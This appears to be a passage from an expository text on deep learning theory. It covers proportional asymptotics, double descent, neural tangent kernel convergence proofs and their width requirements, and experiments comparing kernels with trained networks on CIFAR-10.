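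The new limit also shows when the method fails completely. If the inputs have no effect on the outcome and $p/n$ is above one half, a plane can almost always separate the two outcomes perfectly in a large dataset, which makes the best-fitting coefficients infinite. If the inputs do have an effect, this happens at a lower $p/n$.

### The error peak at p = n

Classical theory cannot describe the case where $p$ exceeds $n$, because it holds $p$ fixed while $n$ grows without bound. Deep learning made this case important, since many networks have more parameters than training examples and fit their training data perfectly.

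With $p > n$, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, studied the set with the smallest sum of squares, which is also where gradient descent ends up if it starts from zero. For independent inputs with variance 1, the excess error in the proportional limit is

$$E = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} & \gamma < 1 \\[2ex] \lVert\beta\rVert^2\left(1-\dfrac{1}{\gamma}\right) + \dfrac{1}{\gamma-1} & \gamma > 1 \end{cases}$$

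Suppose $\lVert\beta\rVert^2 = 5$, so always predicting zero gives an error of 5. The error is 1 at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 9 at $\gamma = 0.9$, and it becomes infinite at $\gamma = 1$. It then falls to about 3.5 at $\gamma = 1.8$ before rising slowly towards 5. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues had called this second fall "double descent" after finding it in neural networks and other methods. The classical formula $p/n$ doesn't predict the peak, since it equals only 1 there.

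The peak occurs because some eigenvalues of $X^TX/n$ are nearly zero when $p$ is close to $n$, so fitting the noise requires very large coefficients. Adding parameters beyond this point gives the model more ways to fit the same data, including some with smaller coefficients. The noise then adds less error, so the second term in the formula shrinks. The first term grows because $n$ observations can determine only $n$ of the $p$ directions in $\beta$.

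In this example, the lowest error occurs well before the peak, so double descent alone does not show that more parameters are better. Hastie and colleagues found that the result depends on how the inputs relate to the target. They also considered inputs that are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables, with a target that depends only on those variables. Each extra input then adds information, and for natural choices of the model's settings, the error keeps falling as $p$ grows from $n$ to infinity. They note that neural networks show a similar pattern.

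The connection to networks is direct because a linearized network is a linear regression whose inputs are the network's gradients. These gradients do not satisfy the theory's assumptions, but *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) reports that the simpler regression model still correctly predicts how several linearized networks behave. The regression model can't show how double descent changes when a network learns its own features.

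### Many sequences through one dataset

Proportional asymptotics usually requires stronger assumptions about the data than the classical limit, which needs only mild conditions on the inputs. Hastie and colleagues assume in their main theorems that the inputs are linear combinations of independent variables, and Sur and Candès assume independent Gaussian inputs. Sur and Candès also tried inputs that imitate genetic data, with values of 0, 1 or 2, and their formulas still worked. But these inputs were also independent, whereas real genetic variants are often correlated.

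The theorist also has to choose the ratio. In Cheng and Montanari's example, a dataset with $n = 1{,}000$ and $p = 50$ could belong to a sequence with $p$ fixed at 50, one with $p = n/20$, or one in which $p$ grows roughly as $n^{0.57}$. The dataset can't show which sequence is right, because the other members are imaginary. Cheng and Montanari add that proportional asymptotics is somewhat unnatural in statistics, where one usually imagines collecting more data of the same kind, because the kind of data changes if $p$ grows with $n$.

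For least squares, the choice matters little at this size. The classical formula gives an error of 0.0500, the proportional one 0.0526 and the exact one 0.0527. The proportional formula is safer because it agrees with the classical one when $p/n$ is small and stays accurate when $p/n$ is larger.

But proportional limits are not always safer. *Overparametrized models* (Montanari, 2025) describes a theorem about kernel regression with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions. The theorem covers kernels that depend only on the angle between two inputs, including the neural tangent kernels of fully connected networks. If the number of training examples $n$ grows faster than $d$ but more slowly than $d^2$, kernel regression learns only the linear part of its target. If $n$ grows faster than $d^2$ but more slowly than $d^3$, it also learns the quadratic part.

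Suppose $d = 100$ and $n = 30{,}000$. The theory predicts that the method learns at most a linear function if we treat this as $n = 300d$ and let $d$ grow, but that it also learns the quadratic part if we treat it as $n \approx d^{2.24}$. Both predictions are correct for their own sequences. The second seems more plausible for the actual dataset, because a quadratic function of 100 inputs has 5,050 second-order coefficients and there are 30,000 examples to estimate them from. A simulation with these values of $d$ and $n$ could show which prediction is more accurate.

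So we should choose a sequence because its formula is accurate for the system we have. Whether anyone would ever collect the larger datasets in the sequence matters only when the goal is to predict what would happen if they did.

### Results that do not need a sequence

Cheng and Montanari try to avoid choosing which quantities grow together. They study ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert b\rVert^2$ to the average squared error to keep the coefficients $b$ small. They give formulas that use the actual sample size and eigenvalues $\sigma_i$ of the input covariance, and they bound the formulas' relative error.

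The main step is to find an effective penalty $\lambda_\star$ that satisfies

$$n\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{\lambda_\star}\right) = \sum_i \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_i+\lambda_\star}$$

The sum on the right is an effective number of parameters. A direction in which the inputs vary a lot, with $\sigma_i$ much larger than $\lambda_\star$, counts as nearly one parameter, while one with $\sigma_i$ much smaller than $\lambda_\star$ hardly counts. The regression then has nearly the same error as the much simpler problem of estimating each coefficient separately from a single noisy measurement of it.

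This approach works even with infinitely many inputs, so the data distribution can stay fixed while $n$ grows. It also shows that the pattern of eigenvalues can matter more than the number of parameters. For example, if the eigenvalues fall as $i^{-2}$ and the penalty shrinks at a matching rate, the error due to noise does not shrink to zero as $n$ grows. If the eigenvalues fall only slightly faster than $1/i$, this error does shrink to zero, but only in proportion to $1/\log n$.

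For ordinary least squares with $p < n$, the formula becomes $p/(n-p) = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. It no longer depends on an imaginary sequence, but its proven accuracy is much weaker than its actual accuracy. When $p/n$ stays away from 0 and 1, the bound on the relative error is an unspecified constant times $n^{-1/5}$. At $n = 100$, $n^{-1/5}$ is about 0.40, while the formula is within about 2 per cent of the exact average at $p = 50$. Cheng and Montanari do not expect the exponent to be the best possible.

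The guarantee is weaker still at $n = 1{,}000$ and $p = 50$, because the general bound for least squares contains the factor $(n/p)^{15.5}$, which is about $10^{20}$. That makes the bound useless in practice, yet the exact calculation shows that the formula is off by only 0.1 per cent. Cheng and Montanari's simulations also suggest that their formulas are accurate well beyond the cases they can prove.

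Their theorems still require assumptions about the data, such as inputs built from independent variables, and apply only to ridge regression and least squares. Nobody has a comparable formula for deep networks that learn features, so theorists must still choose a sequence when studying them.

### When width, data and training time are all large

The order in which quantities go to infinity can also change the answer. In the regression with $\lVert\beta\rVert^2 = 5$, letting $n$ go to infinity before $p$ gives an error of 0. Letting $p$ go to infinity first gives an error of 5, because the data then determine $\beta$ along almost none of its directions. If both grow with $p = n/2$, the error is 1.

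The deep linear network from the discussion of finite-size corrections behaves similarly. The relative covariance between its neurons' squared values goes to 0 if width goes to infinity first, and to infinity if depth does so first. If both grow with depth fixed at a fifth of the width, the relative covariance approaches $e^{0.4} - 1$, or about 0.49.

The choice of which quantities grow together also affects whether training changes the hidden representations, which stay fixed in the standard kernel limit. In *Feature Learning in the Proportional Depth-Width Limit*, Li lets depth and width grow together while making the activation functions closer to linear. The representations then change by an amount that does not vanish in the limit. The calculation covers only one step of training.

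Training time matters in a similar way, because the kernel of a wide network changes at a rate of about 1/width. Over a fixed training time, the total change vanishes as width grows. If training time grows in proportion to width and some training errors persist, the total change need not vanish.

Simon and colleagues note that some pairs of limits can be taken in either order if the parametrization is sensible, but in many other cases the result depends on a ratio. The ratio of data to parameters is especially important for large models. To get the best performance from a given amount of computation, developers increase the two roughly in proportion. Doubling the width of every layer gives about four times as many weights, so it calls for about four times as much data. The standard kernel limit keeps the data fixed, so the number of examples per parameter goes to zero. Simon and colleagues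 point out that an infinitely large model can fit any fixed dataset perfectly, so this limit cannot explain how performance improves with model size and data together.

Unlike a statistician with a single dataset, AI companies actually train families of larger and larger models, and they use the small ones to predict how the large ones will perform. A theory of that prediction has to let data and training time grow as they do in practice. Li suggests that scaling laws might describe how fast such a family approaches its limit. Working out that limit would require letting width, depth, data and training steps grow together. This is technically difficult, so most existing work lets only width and depth grow.

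## Worked case: what the neural tangent kernel papers proved

Between 2018 and 2021, research on the neural tangent kernel grew from one conference paper into a large literature. It seemed to explain both why gradient descent can fit the training data and why very large networks still predict well on new data. As before, $n$ is the width of a network and $m$ is the number of training examples.

### Two puzzles about large networks

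AlexNet, which won an image recognition competition in 2012, had about 60 million parameters, and VGG, two years later, had more than 130 million. Classical statistics suggests that such large models should fit the noise in their training data and predict badly, but these predicted well. Quanta Magazine's *A New Link to an Old Model Could Crack the Mystery* (2021) describes how Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues made this more puzzling by showing that the same networks, trained by the same algorithm, could also memorize altered data without learning anything general. For example, the training error still fell to zero when the labels were assigned at random.

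A network with more parameters than training examples can usually fit any labels with some setting of its parameters. But as *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du et al., 2018) points out, this does not explain why gradient descent finds such a setting. The loss is a non-convex function of the parameters, so gradient descent might get stuck before reaching one.

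The random labels also ruled out the simplest explanation of why the networks predict well, which is that they can't memorize. Jacot and colleagues noted that kernel methods, too, can fit random labels and still predict well when the labels are real. An exact link between networks and kernels therefore looked promising.

### From random networks to trained ones

Part of this link was already known. In 1994 Radford Neal showed that a random network with one hidden layer becomes a Gaussian process at infinite width. Two groups, one including Jaehoon Lee and Yasaman Bahri and the other led by Alexander Matthews, extended this to deep networks in papers published in 2018. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* that these results describe networks in which training adjusts only the last layer. Training is then a convex problem, so the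 main difficulty, non-convexity, is absent.

Jacot and colleagues studied the training of all layers. They proved that, before training, the kernel converges to a fixed function as the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity one after another. This function depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights. They also proved that the kernel stays close to this function throughout any fixed training time. This second result assumes a smooth activation function and training errors whose total over that time stays bounded, as it does for the squared loss.

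They also gave a rule for calculating the limiting kernel layer by layer. Without biases, it is

$$K^{(\ell+1)}(x,x') = \Sigma^{(\ell+1)}(x,x') + K^{(\ell)}(x,x')\,\dot\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}(x,x')$$

$$\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}(x,x') = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(u)\sigma(v)], \qquad \dot\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}(x,x') = \mathbb{E}[\sigma'(u)\sigma'(v)]$$

where $u$ and $v$ are Gaussian numbers whose variances and covariance come from $\Sigma^{(\ell)}$. The term $\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}$ is the contribution of the top layer, and the product carries up the contributions of the layers below.

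This answers the question about fitting, at least for the limit system, where the kernel is fixed and has positive eigenvalues, so every training error goes to zero. The squared loss is convex in the network's outputs, though not in its parameters. The theorem did not establish how wide a finite network has to be, and it did not cover the ReLU or unlimited training time.

### How the convergence proof works

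Du and colleagues filled these gaps for two-layer ReLU networks. In their main theorem, the output weights $a_i$ are fixed at random values of $+1$ or $-1$ and gradient descent trains only the input weights $w_i$. Every input has length one, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. If $u(t)$ is the list of the network's $m$ predictions at time $t$ and $y$ is the list of labels, then for very small steps

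$$\frac{du}{dt} = H(t)\,(y - u(t)), \qquad H_{ij}(t) = (x_i \cdot x_j)\,p_{ij}(t)$$

where $p_{ij}(t)$ is the fraction of neurons that are switched on for both $x_i$ and $x_j$. The matrix $H$ is the part of the neural tangent kernel that comes from the input weights.

The proof starts with a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of $H$. At infinite width and before training, $p_{ij} = (\pi - \theta_{ij})/2\pi$, where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the two inputs. The smallest eigenvalue of this limiting matrix, $\lambda_0$, is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel, but it shrinks as two inputs get closer to parallel. For two inputs 60 degrees apart, the matrix has 1/2 on its diagonal and 1/6 elsewhere, so $\lambda_0 = 1/3$. For two inputs one degree apart, the matrix's two rows are nearly equal, and $\lambda_0$ is about 0.003. Once $n$ is larger than about $m^2/\lambda_0^2$, the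 smallest eigenvalue for a random finite network is very likely at least $\tfrac{3}{4}\lambda_0$.

The next step is to show that $H$ changes little if the weights stay near their starting values. A ReLU neuron affects $H$ only through whether it is on or off. If its weights move by at most $R$, it can switch for a given input only if $w_i \cdot x$ started between $-R$ and $R$, which happens with probability about $0.8R$. With $R = 0.01$, fewer than one neuron in a hundred can switch for that input. Each entry of $H$ therefore changes by at most about $1.6R$ on average. Du and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the changes to all $m^2$ entries add up to lower the smallest eigenvalue. The eigenvalue still stays above $\lambda_0/2$ if $R$ is a small constant times $\lambda_0/m^2$.

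While the eigenvalue stays above $\lambda_0/2$, the error shrinks exponentially:

$$\lVert y - u(t)\rVert^2 \le e^{-\lambda_0 t}\,\lVert y - u(0)\rVert^2$$

Each neuron's weights move at a speed of at most $\sqrt{m/n}\,\lVert y-u(t)\rVert$. Because the error shrinks so fast, the total distance is finite, however long training lasts:

$$R' = \frac{2\sqrt{m}\,\lVert y - u(0)\rVert}{\sqrt{n}\,\lambda_0}$$

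This argument works if $R' < R$, although it looks circular because the weights stay close only if the eigenvalue stays large, and vice versa. Suppose some neuron's weights eventually moved a distance $R$. Until then the eigenvalue was large enough, so the weights can have moved at most $R'$, which is less than $R$. This is a contradiction, so no neuron's weights move that far.

The same result holds for ordinary gradient descent with a step size $\eta$ of order $\lambda_0/m^2$ or less. Each step then multiplies the squared error by at most $1 - \eta\lambda_0/2$, so the error shrinks geometrically.

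The theorem holds for any labels of bounded size, including random ones. It can therefore explain why networks fit random labels, but it cannot by itself explain why they predict well when the labels are real. Arora and colleagues proved that a wide enough trained ReLU network makes nearly the same prediction on a new input as kernel regression. This reduced the problem to explaining why kernel regression predicts well on real labels, which researchers still had to do.

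### The width the theorems require

The condition $R' < R$ determines the width. The initial squared error is about $m$, so $R'$ is about $m/(\sqrt{n}\lambda_0)$, and this must be smaller than about $\lambda_0/m^2$. Rearranging gives a width of order $m^6/\lambda_0^4$. The full condition of Du and colleagues also includes the probability $\delta$ that the random start is a bad one:

$$n \ge C\,\frac{m^6}{\lambda_0^4\,\delta^3}$$

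for some constant $C$. They tested their predictions on 1,000 random points in 1,000 dimensions with random labels. Wider networks learned faster, their weights moved less and fewer of their neurons switched, as the proof suggests. For data like these, $\lambda_0$ is about 1/4. With a 10 per cent chance of failure, the theorem would require about $3 \times 10^{23}$ neurons even if $C$ were 1.

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, has 50,000 training images, and $50{,}000^6$ is about $1.6 \times 10^{28}$. The other factors make this number larger, because $\lambda_0$ cannot exceed 1/2. The networks trained on CIFAR-10 in these studies had about a thousand channels per layer.

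Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, extended the result to deep ReLU networks, including convolutional and residual ones. They showed that near a random start, the slope of the loss is large whenever the loss is large, so gradient descent cannot get stuck where the loss is large. The required width grows only polynomially with depth, whereas in a competing proof by Du and others it grows exponentially for fully connected networks. They did not specify the polynomial but admitted that it was quite large. Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, put the required width at $m^{24}L^{12}/\phi^8$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers and $\phi$ is the smallest distance between two inputs. They reduced it to $m^8L^{12}/\phi^4$.

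Later work reduced these powers further. For two-layer networks, Munteanu, Omlor and colleagues (2022) needed a width of only $m^2/\lambda_0^2$ in *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization*. They started the neurons in identical pairs with opposite output weights, so that the initial output was exactly zero. They also note that an earlier paper by Song and Yang, whose title refers to a quadratic width, in general achieved only $m^4$. For deep networks, *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (2021) required one layer of width $m^3$ for certain data distributions. *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer* (2020) required one layer of width $m$, but its result does not cover the ReLU.

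| Source | Networks | Width in terms of $m$ | Value for 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Two-layer ReLU | $m^6$ | $1.6 \times 10^{28}$ |
| Song and Yang | Two-layer ReLU | $m^4$ | $6 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Munteanu and colleagues | Two-layer ReLU | $m^2$ | $2.5 \times 10^{9}$ |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Deep ReLU | $m^{24}$ | $6 \times 10^{112}$ |
| Zou and Gu | Deep ReLU | $m^8$ | $4 \times 10^{37}$ |
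| *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* | Deep ReLU, one wide layer | $m^3$ | $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ |
| *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer* | Deep, smooth activation, one wide layer | $m$ | 50,000 |

The values leave out constants and every factor except $m$. Some of the remaining gap is unavoidable in a theorem that covers all possible data. According to Munteanu and colleagues, a two-layer network needs at least about $m$ neurons to fit arbitrary labels on worst-case inputs. Real data are easier to fit. *Towards moderate overparameterization* (2019) reports that in many cases networks fit their training data once their parameters outnumber the examples by a constant factor.

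Classification can also need far fewer neurons if the kernel separates the classes by a clear margin $\gamma$. Ji and Telgarsky proved in 2020 that a width of order $\gamma^{-8}\log m$ is enough for two-layer networks with the logistic loss, and Munteanu and colleagues reduced this to $\gamma^{-2}\log m$. For 50,000 examples and a margin of 0.1, the first bound gives about a billion neurons and the second about 1,100, before constants. A margin that large would be unlikely with random labels, so these results explain much less of the original puzzle.

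These theorems prove that certain widths are sufficient, but not that they are necessary. A far narrower network may still fit its data, either for the reason given in the proof or for a different one. Allen-Zhu and colleagues found a hint of a different reason when they plotted the loss around the training path of a VGG network on CIFAR-10. The slope was still large enough to reduce the loss, as in their theorem, even though in practice weights often move further than the theorem allows.

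### Comparing networks with their linearizations

Experiments could test much narrower networks than the theorems covered. Lee and colleagues proved in 2019 that, for a small enough learning rate, the outputs of a network of width $n$ stay within about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its linearization's outputs throughout training. They then trained several networks alongside their linearizations. One was a fully connected ReLU network with five hidden layers of width 2,048, trained on 256 CIFAR-10 images to separate two categories. Its predictions and even individual weights followed the linearized equations closely.

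This network's own kernel, measured at random initialization, gave better predictions than the infinite-width kernel. This is because the initial kernel of a network of width $n$ differs from the infinite-width one by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, while training changes it by only about $1/n$. At a width of 2,048, these factors are about 0.022 and 0.0005, so most of the finite-size correction exists before training begins.

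When Lee and colleagues varied the training set from 32 to 4,096 examples, the difference between the network and its linearization grew with the number of examples and shrank with width. Even so, the two still matched for their large residual network on the full CIFAR-10 training set. They concluded that "a surprising number of realistic neural networks" might be in the kernel regime, but that some layers of modern networks might be far from it.

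### The exact kernel on CIFAR-10

The infinite-width kernel was hard to test on images because convolutional networks apply the same weights at every position in an image, so computing the kernel requires comparing every pair of positions in every pair of images. Arora and colleagues found an exact method that takes on the order of $2.6 \times 10^{15}$ operations per layer for 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels. They ran it using custom GPU code.

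They compared the kernels with trained networks that had 1,024 channels per layer. To keep the comparison fair, they used no data augmentation, batch normalization or other common aids to training. Some versions had global average pooling, which averages each channel over the whole image before the final layer. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

| Depth | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
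|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 70.5 |
| 4 | 60.2 | 65.5 | 80.9 | 75.9 |
| 6 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 83.8 | 76.7 |
| 11 | 69.5 | 65.9 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| 21 | 75.6 | 64.1 | 83.3 | 77.1 |

The best kernel reached 77.4 per cent accuracy, 10 percentage points above the previous record for a method with a fixed kernel. This result showed that a limit without feature learning could do fairly well on real images. Pooling helped both kernels and networks, which suggests that some of a network's success comes from its architecture.

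The trained network of the same depth was still 5.5 points better, so the kernel made about a third more errors. Without pooling, the kernel was ahead at depths 3 to 6, but by depth 21 the network had gained almost 16 points and the kernel none, leaving the kernel 11.5 points behind. Arora and colleagues concluded that finite width has benefits and that theory in the kernel regime could not yet fully explain the success of neural networks. But the experiment does not isolate width as the cause, because they also chose the networks' learning rates for accuracy, and a large learning rate can take a network out of the kernel regime.

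They also found that approximating the kernel with the gradients of a random finite network, as earlier work had done, gave much worse accuracy than the exact kernel. Even for telling aeroplanes from cars, linearizing a network could lower accuracy by 5 percentage points. A kernel built from a network of practical size can therefore be a poor approximation of the infinite-width one.

### How the results were received

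Research grew fastest in 2019. In their 2022 review of proofs that wide networks converge, Munteanu and colleagues list one paper from 2018, eleven from 2019, and three each from 2020 and 2021. The list is a selection from one part of the field, but it shows how quickly theorists took up the idea. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) says the kernel results also revived interest in kernel regression, and it still ranks neural tangent kernel theory among the most successful tools for analysing networks.

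Researchers disagreed early about how much the theorems explained. Chizat and colleagues argued in 2018 that lazy training might be too simple to account for deep learning, and Arora and colleagues answered that their kernel at least performed well on CIFAR-10. The widths the theorems required were also a known weakness. Zou and Gu called the earlier width conditions unrealistic, and *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?* (2019) described a "huge gap" between theory and practice.

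Press coverage was more hopeful, though it included sceptics. In 2021, Quanta Magazine presented the link to kernels as a possible solution to the mystery of deep learning. Simon Du told the magazine that learning theorists were excited because they could prove convergence in the idealized case. Mikhail Belkin said a complete equivalence would "change the whole game". Zhang, whose experiments had sharpened the puzzle, thought there were still gaps to fill, since practical networks have finite width and their parameters can change a lot.

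An article in Communications of the ACM called the paper by Jacot and colleagues "highly cited" and reported a similar range of views. Belkin thought that kernels might already contain the most interesting features of neural networks. Boaz Barak replied that networks learn features from data, so explaining their success requires going beyond kernels. Andrea Montanari said it was easy to find problems that networks handle well and no kernel method does. Jacot accepted that networks are not always close to kernel methods, but argued that the neural tangent kernel is still useful when they aren't, because it then changes during training and can show what different architectures are sensitive to.

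## Worked case: testing the kernel limit against trained networks

While some theorists were proving convergence theorems in the kernel regime, others argued that it was the wrong regime to study. Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, objected that an infinite network with a fixed kernel cannot learn representations.

The charge contains three claims: that real networks are too narrow, or too deep for their width, to behave as the theorems describe; that the limit removes feature learning, which most needs explaining; and that kernels mispredict how well networks perform. Any of these could be true without the others, and the evidence for them differs in strength.

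### Lazy training without width

Chizat and colleagues use a rescaling argument to show why a network need not be wide to train lazily. If a smooth model $h(w)$ has zero output at the start of training and its output is multiplied by a large constant $\alpha$, the parameters need to move only about $1/\alpha$ to change the scaled output by one. The gradient of $h$ hardly changes over that distance, so the model behaves like its linearization.

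This works even with a single parameter. Suppose $h(w) = w^2 - 1$, training starts at $w = 1$, and the target output is 1. With $\alpha = 1$, training ends at $w \approx 1.41$, and the slope of $h$ grows by 41 per cent. With $\alpha = 100$, it ends at $w \approx 1.005$, and the slope grows by only 0.5 per cent.

For the squared loss and a target $y$, the quantity that controls laziness is

$$\kappa = \lVert h(w_0) - y\rVert\,\frac{\lVert D^2h(w_0)\rVert}{\lVert Dh(w_0)\rVert^2}$$

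where $Dh$ and $D^2h$ are the first and second derivatives of the model. Training is lazy if $\kappa$ is much smaller than 1. Multiplying the model by $\alpha$ multiplies the numerator of the fraction by $\alpha$ and the denominator by $\alpha^2$, so $\kappa$ falls as $1/\alpha$. In the one-parameter example it falls from 0.5 to 0.005.

For a two-layer network of width $n$ with output multiplier $\alpha(n)$, the average of $\kappa$ is at most of order

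$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n} + \frac{1}{n\,\alpha(n)}$$

With the standard multiplier $1/\sqrt{n}$, both terms shrink as the network gets wider, but with $1/n$ the second term stays the same size at any width, so the network need not become lazy. Width leads to the kernel regime only because the standard multiplier lets the model's scale grow with width.

Chizat and colleagues then tested whether laziness is harmful. They trained two-layer networks to imitate a network of three neurons with 100 inputs. With the multiplier $1/\sqrt{n}$, test error rose as the networks widened, while with $1/n$ it stayed close to zero. They also multiplied the output of VGG-11, a convolutional network, by constants from 1 to $10^7$. As the constant increased, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell substantially and then levelled off. Widened versions of VGG-11 and a ResNet classified 89.7 and 91.0 per cent of test images correctly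 after ordinary training, but only 61.7 and 56.7 per cent after lazy training.

These last figures exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by using a fixed kernel. The lazy networks did not come close to fitting their own training images, reaching only 61.0 and 55.0 per cent on them, because some eigenvalues of their kernel matrices were very small. The exact kernel that Arora and colleagues computed got 77.4 per cent, and two older methods with fixed features got 82.3 and 84.2. A fair estimate of what the networks gain by leaving the kernel regime is therefore closer to 10 points than to 30.

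### How far trained networks are from the limit

The convergence theorems require enormous widths, and recent work has not reduced them much. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (2026) gives a version of the argument checked by the proof assistant Lean, and the theorem still needs $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ neurons on small test problems. Finding out whether narrower networks are in the kernel regime anyway requires measuring the kernel of a trained network.

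Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked the kernel of ResNet20, a convolutional network, as it trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The kernel changed quickly during the first two or three epochs (passes through the training data), then at a slower, steady rate. They also stopped ordinary training at various times, replaced the network with its linearization at that point, and trained only the linear model. In the kernel regime the stopping time would make no difference, but linearizing after three or four epochs led to less than a third of the error from linearizing at the start. Linearizing after 30 to 90 epochs was about as good as ordinary training for all 200.

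A large learning rate could have caused this, since the limit theorems assume small steps. So Fort and colleagues also continued ordinary training from each stopping point with a very low learning rate. Training at this low rate still beat the linearized model if the switch came within the first few epochs. Large steps are not the whole explanation, since at practical widths the kernel also changes in useful ways when the steps are small.

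Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, disagreed that the kernel goes through a distinct early phase. They plotted the test error of kernels taken from different points in training against training time, on logarithmic axes. The error barely changed for about half an epoch, then fell along a straight line for the rest of the run. A straight line on such a plot means that each doubling of the training time cuts the error by the same factor. On ordinary axes, the same curve looks like a sudden drop followed by slow progress. The two groups' measurements are compatible, and both show the kernel changing far too much for the limit to describe all of training.

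Vyas and colleagues also widened a convolutional network while keeping its training set at 4,000 images. Its test error first fell, then rose towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The effect was clearer in a second experiment with 1,000 images of digits and up to 4,096 channels. The theorem is thus right that very wide networks of this kind approach the kernel, but they work best at a smaller width.

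*On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) cites a theorem that requires the width to grow as the sixth power of the depth, so a network twice as deep has to be 64 times as wide.

One theorem about natural gradient descent, an optimizer that should converge very quickly in the kernel regime, has two conditions. The kernel matrix must have only positive eigenvalues at the start of training, and the network's gradients must stay nearly constant in a region around the starting weights. In tests on a toy problem with 16 training points, a width of about 500 was enough to meet the first condition, but the second failed even at a width of 10 million. For a convolutional network on 400 CIFAR-10 images, the gradients varied by many orders of magnitude more than the theorem allows, and adding data made this worse.

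This result is weaker than it looks because the condition must hold for every set of weights within a certain distance of the initial weights, while training follows only one path. When the condition fails, the proof does not apply, but the network might still train as the theorem predicts.

Wenger and colleagues got more direct evidence from two practical problems. The first involved algorithms that repeatedly choose an action, observe a reward and use a network to estimate which action is best. Kernel theory gives a formula for how much these algorithms should explore unfamiliar actions. At widths of 100 and 1,024, the formula led to so much exploration that the algorithm often did no better than choosing at random. Replacing the formula with a well-chosen constant worked much better. The second problem was forgetting, where a network gets worse at old tasks as it learns new ones. Wider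 networks should forget less if their weights barely move. Greater width reduced forgetting in shallow networks, but not in deeper convolutional networks that had trained fully on each task. The weights of these deeper networks moved a long way at every width tested.

The claim about size is therefore correct for convolutional networks on ordinary image datasets. But "too narrow" is misleading because it suggests that a wider network would be better. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), initialization scale, learning rate and width together determine whether a network is lazy, even when it is infinitely wide.

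### What a fixed kernel cannot learn efficiently

The claim about feature learning is partly true by definition, since representations do not change in the limit. The important question is how much a network loses when its representations stay fixed, and several theorists looked for simple functions that networks learn easily and kernels do not.

*On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) begins with a linear target $w^* \cdot x$ in $d$ dimensions, where $w^*$ has length one. Suppose the only available features are $w_i \cdot x$ for $r$ random directions $w_i$. Any combination of them lies in a random $r$-dimensional subspace, which on average contains a share $r/d$ of the squared length of $w^*$. With 100 dimensions and 50 features, the combination therefore misses at least half of that squared length on average. A single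 neuron with trainable weights would turn until it pointed along $w^*$.

In this example 100 features are enough, so the cost is modest. For a ReLU neuron, Yehudai and Shamir proved that it can be exponential in $d$. Their proof uses a wave $\psi(w \cdot x)$ that oscillates many times along the direction $w$. Waves in different random directions are almost uncorrelated, and in high dimensions there are exponentially many such directions. Any fixed function $f$ is therefore almost uncorrelated with nearly all of the waves. On average over $w$, the squared correlation is at most

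$$20\,\lVert f\rVert^2 e^{-cd}$$

for some constant $c$. A combination of $r$ fixed features with small coefficients $u_i$ inherits this problem, so it can match a typical wave only if $r$ or the coefficients are exponentially large. But the wave is itself a sum of $6d^2 + 1$ ReLU neurons and a constant. If the features could approximate each of these neurons cheaply, they could approximate the wave cheaply too. At least one of the neurons must therefore be expensive, and approximating it with a squared error of at most 1/50 requires

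$$r \max_i |u_i| \ge \frac{e^{cd}}{200\,d^4}$$

where $c$ is again some positive constant. The result covers kernel methods, whose features are the functions $K(x_j, x)$, with one for each training example. Gradient descent can learn a single ReLU neuron without difficulty.

The theorem requires great precision, however. The hard-to-approximate neuron has weights of length $d^3$, so with $d = 100$ inputs, $w \cdot x is typically about a million, and an error of 1/50 is tiny by comparison. An ordinary neuron, with weights of length one and no bias, is much easier to approximate. About 73 per cent of its variance comes from its linear part and 23 per cent from its quadratic part. According to the kernel regression theorem that Montanari describes, a kernel can learn both parts from many more than $d^2$ examples ($d^2$ is 10,000 when $d = 100$). Only about 3 per cent of the variance is then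 left, but to learn more, the kernel would need on the order of $d^4$ examples, or 100 million. A network with one hidden neuron needs about $d \log d$ examples, or roughly 460, ignoring constants.

In *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) calculated the exact gap in error between a fully trained network of $n$ neurons and its linearization, for quadratic targets and unlimited data. The linearized network can fit the target only along the $n$ random directions that its neurons start with. Suppose the target is the sum of the squares of 5 out of 100 inputs, minus its mean, and there are 50 neurons. Their formula gives the linearized network an error of about 26 per cent of the target's variance. The trained network has zero error because its neurons turn towards the 5 directions that determine the target. With 100 neurons or more,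 the random directions span the whole space, so the linearized network also fits the target and the trained network loses its advantage. Ghorbani and colleagues expect the advantage to persist in wide networks for polynomials of higher degree.

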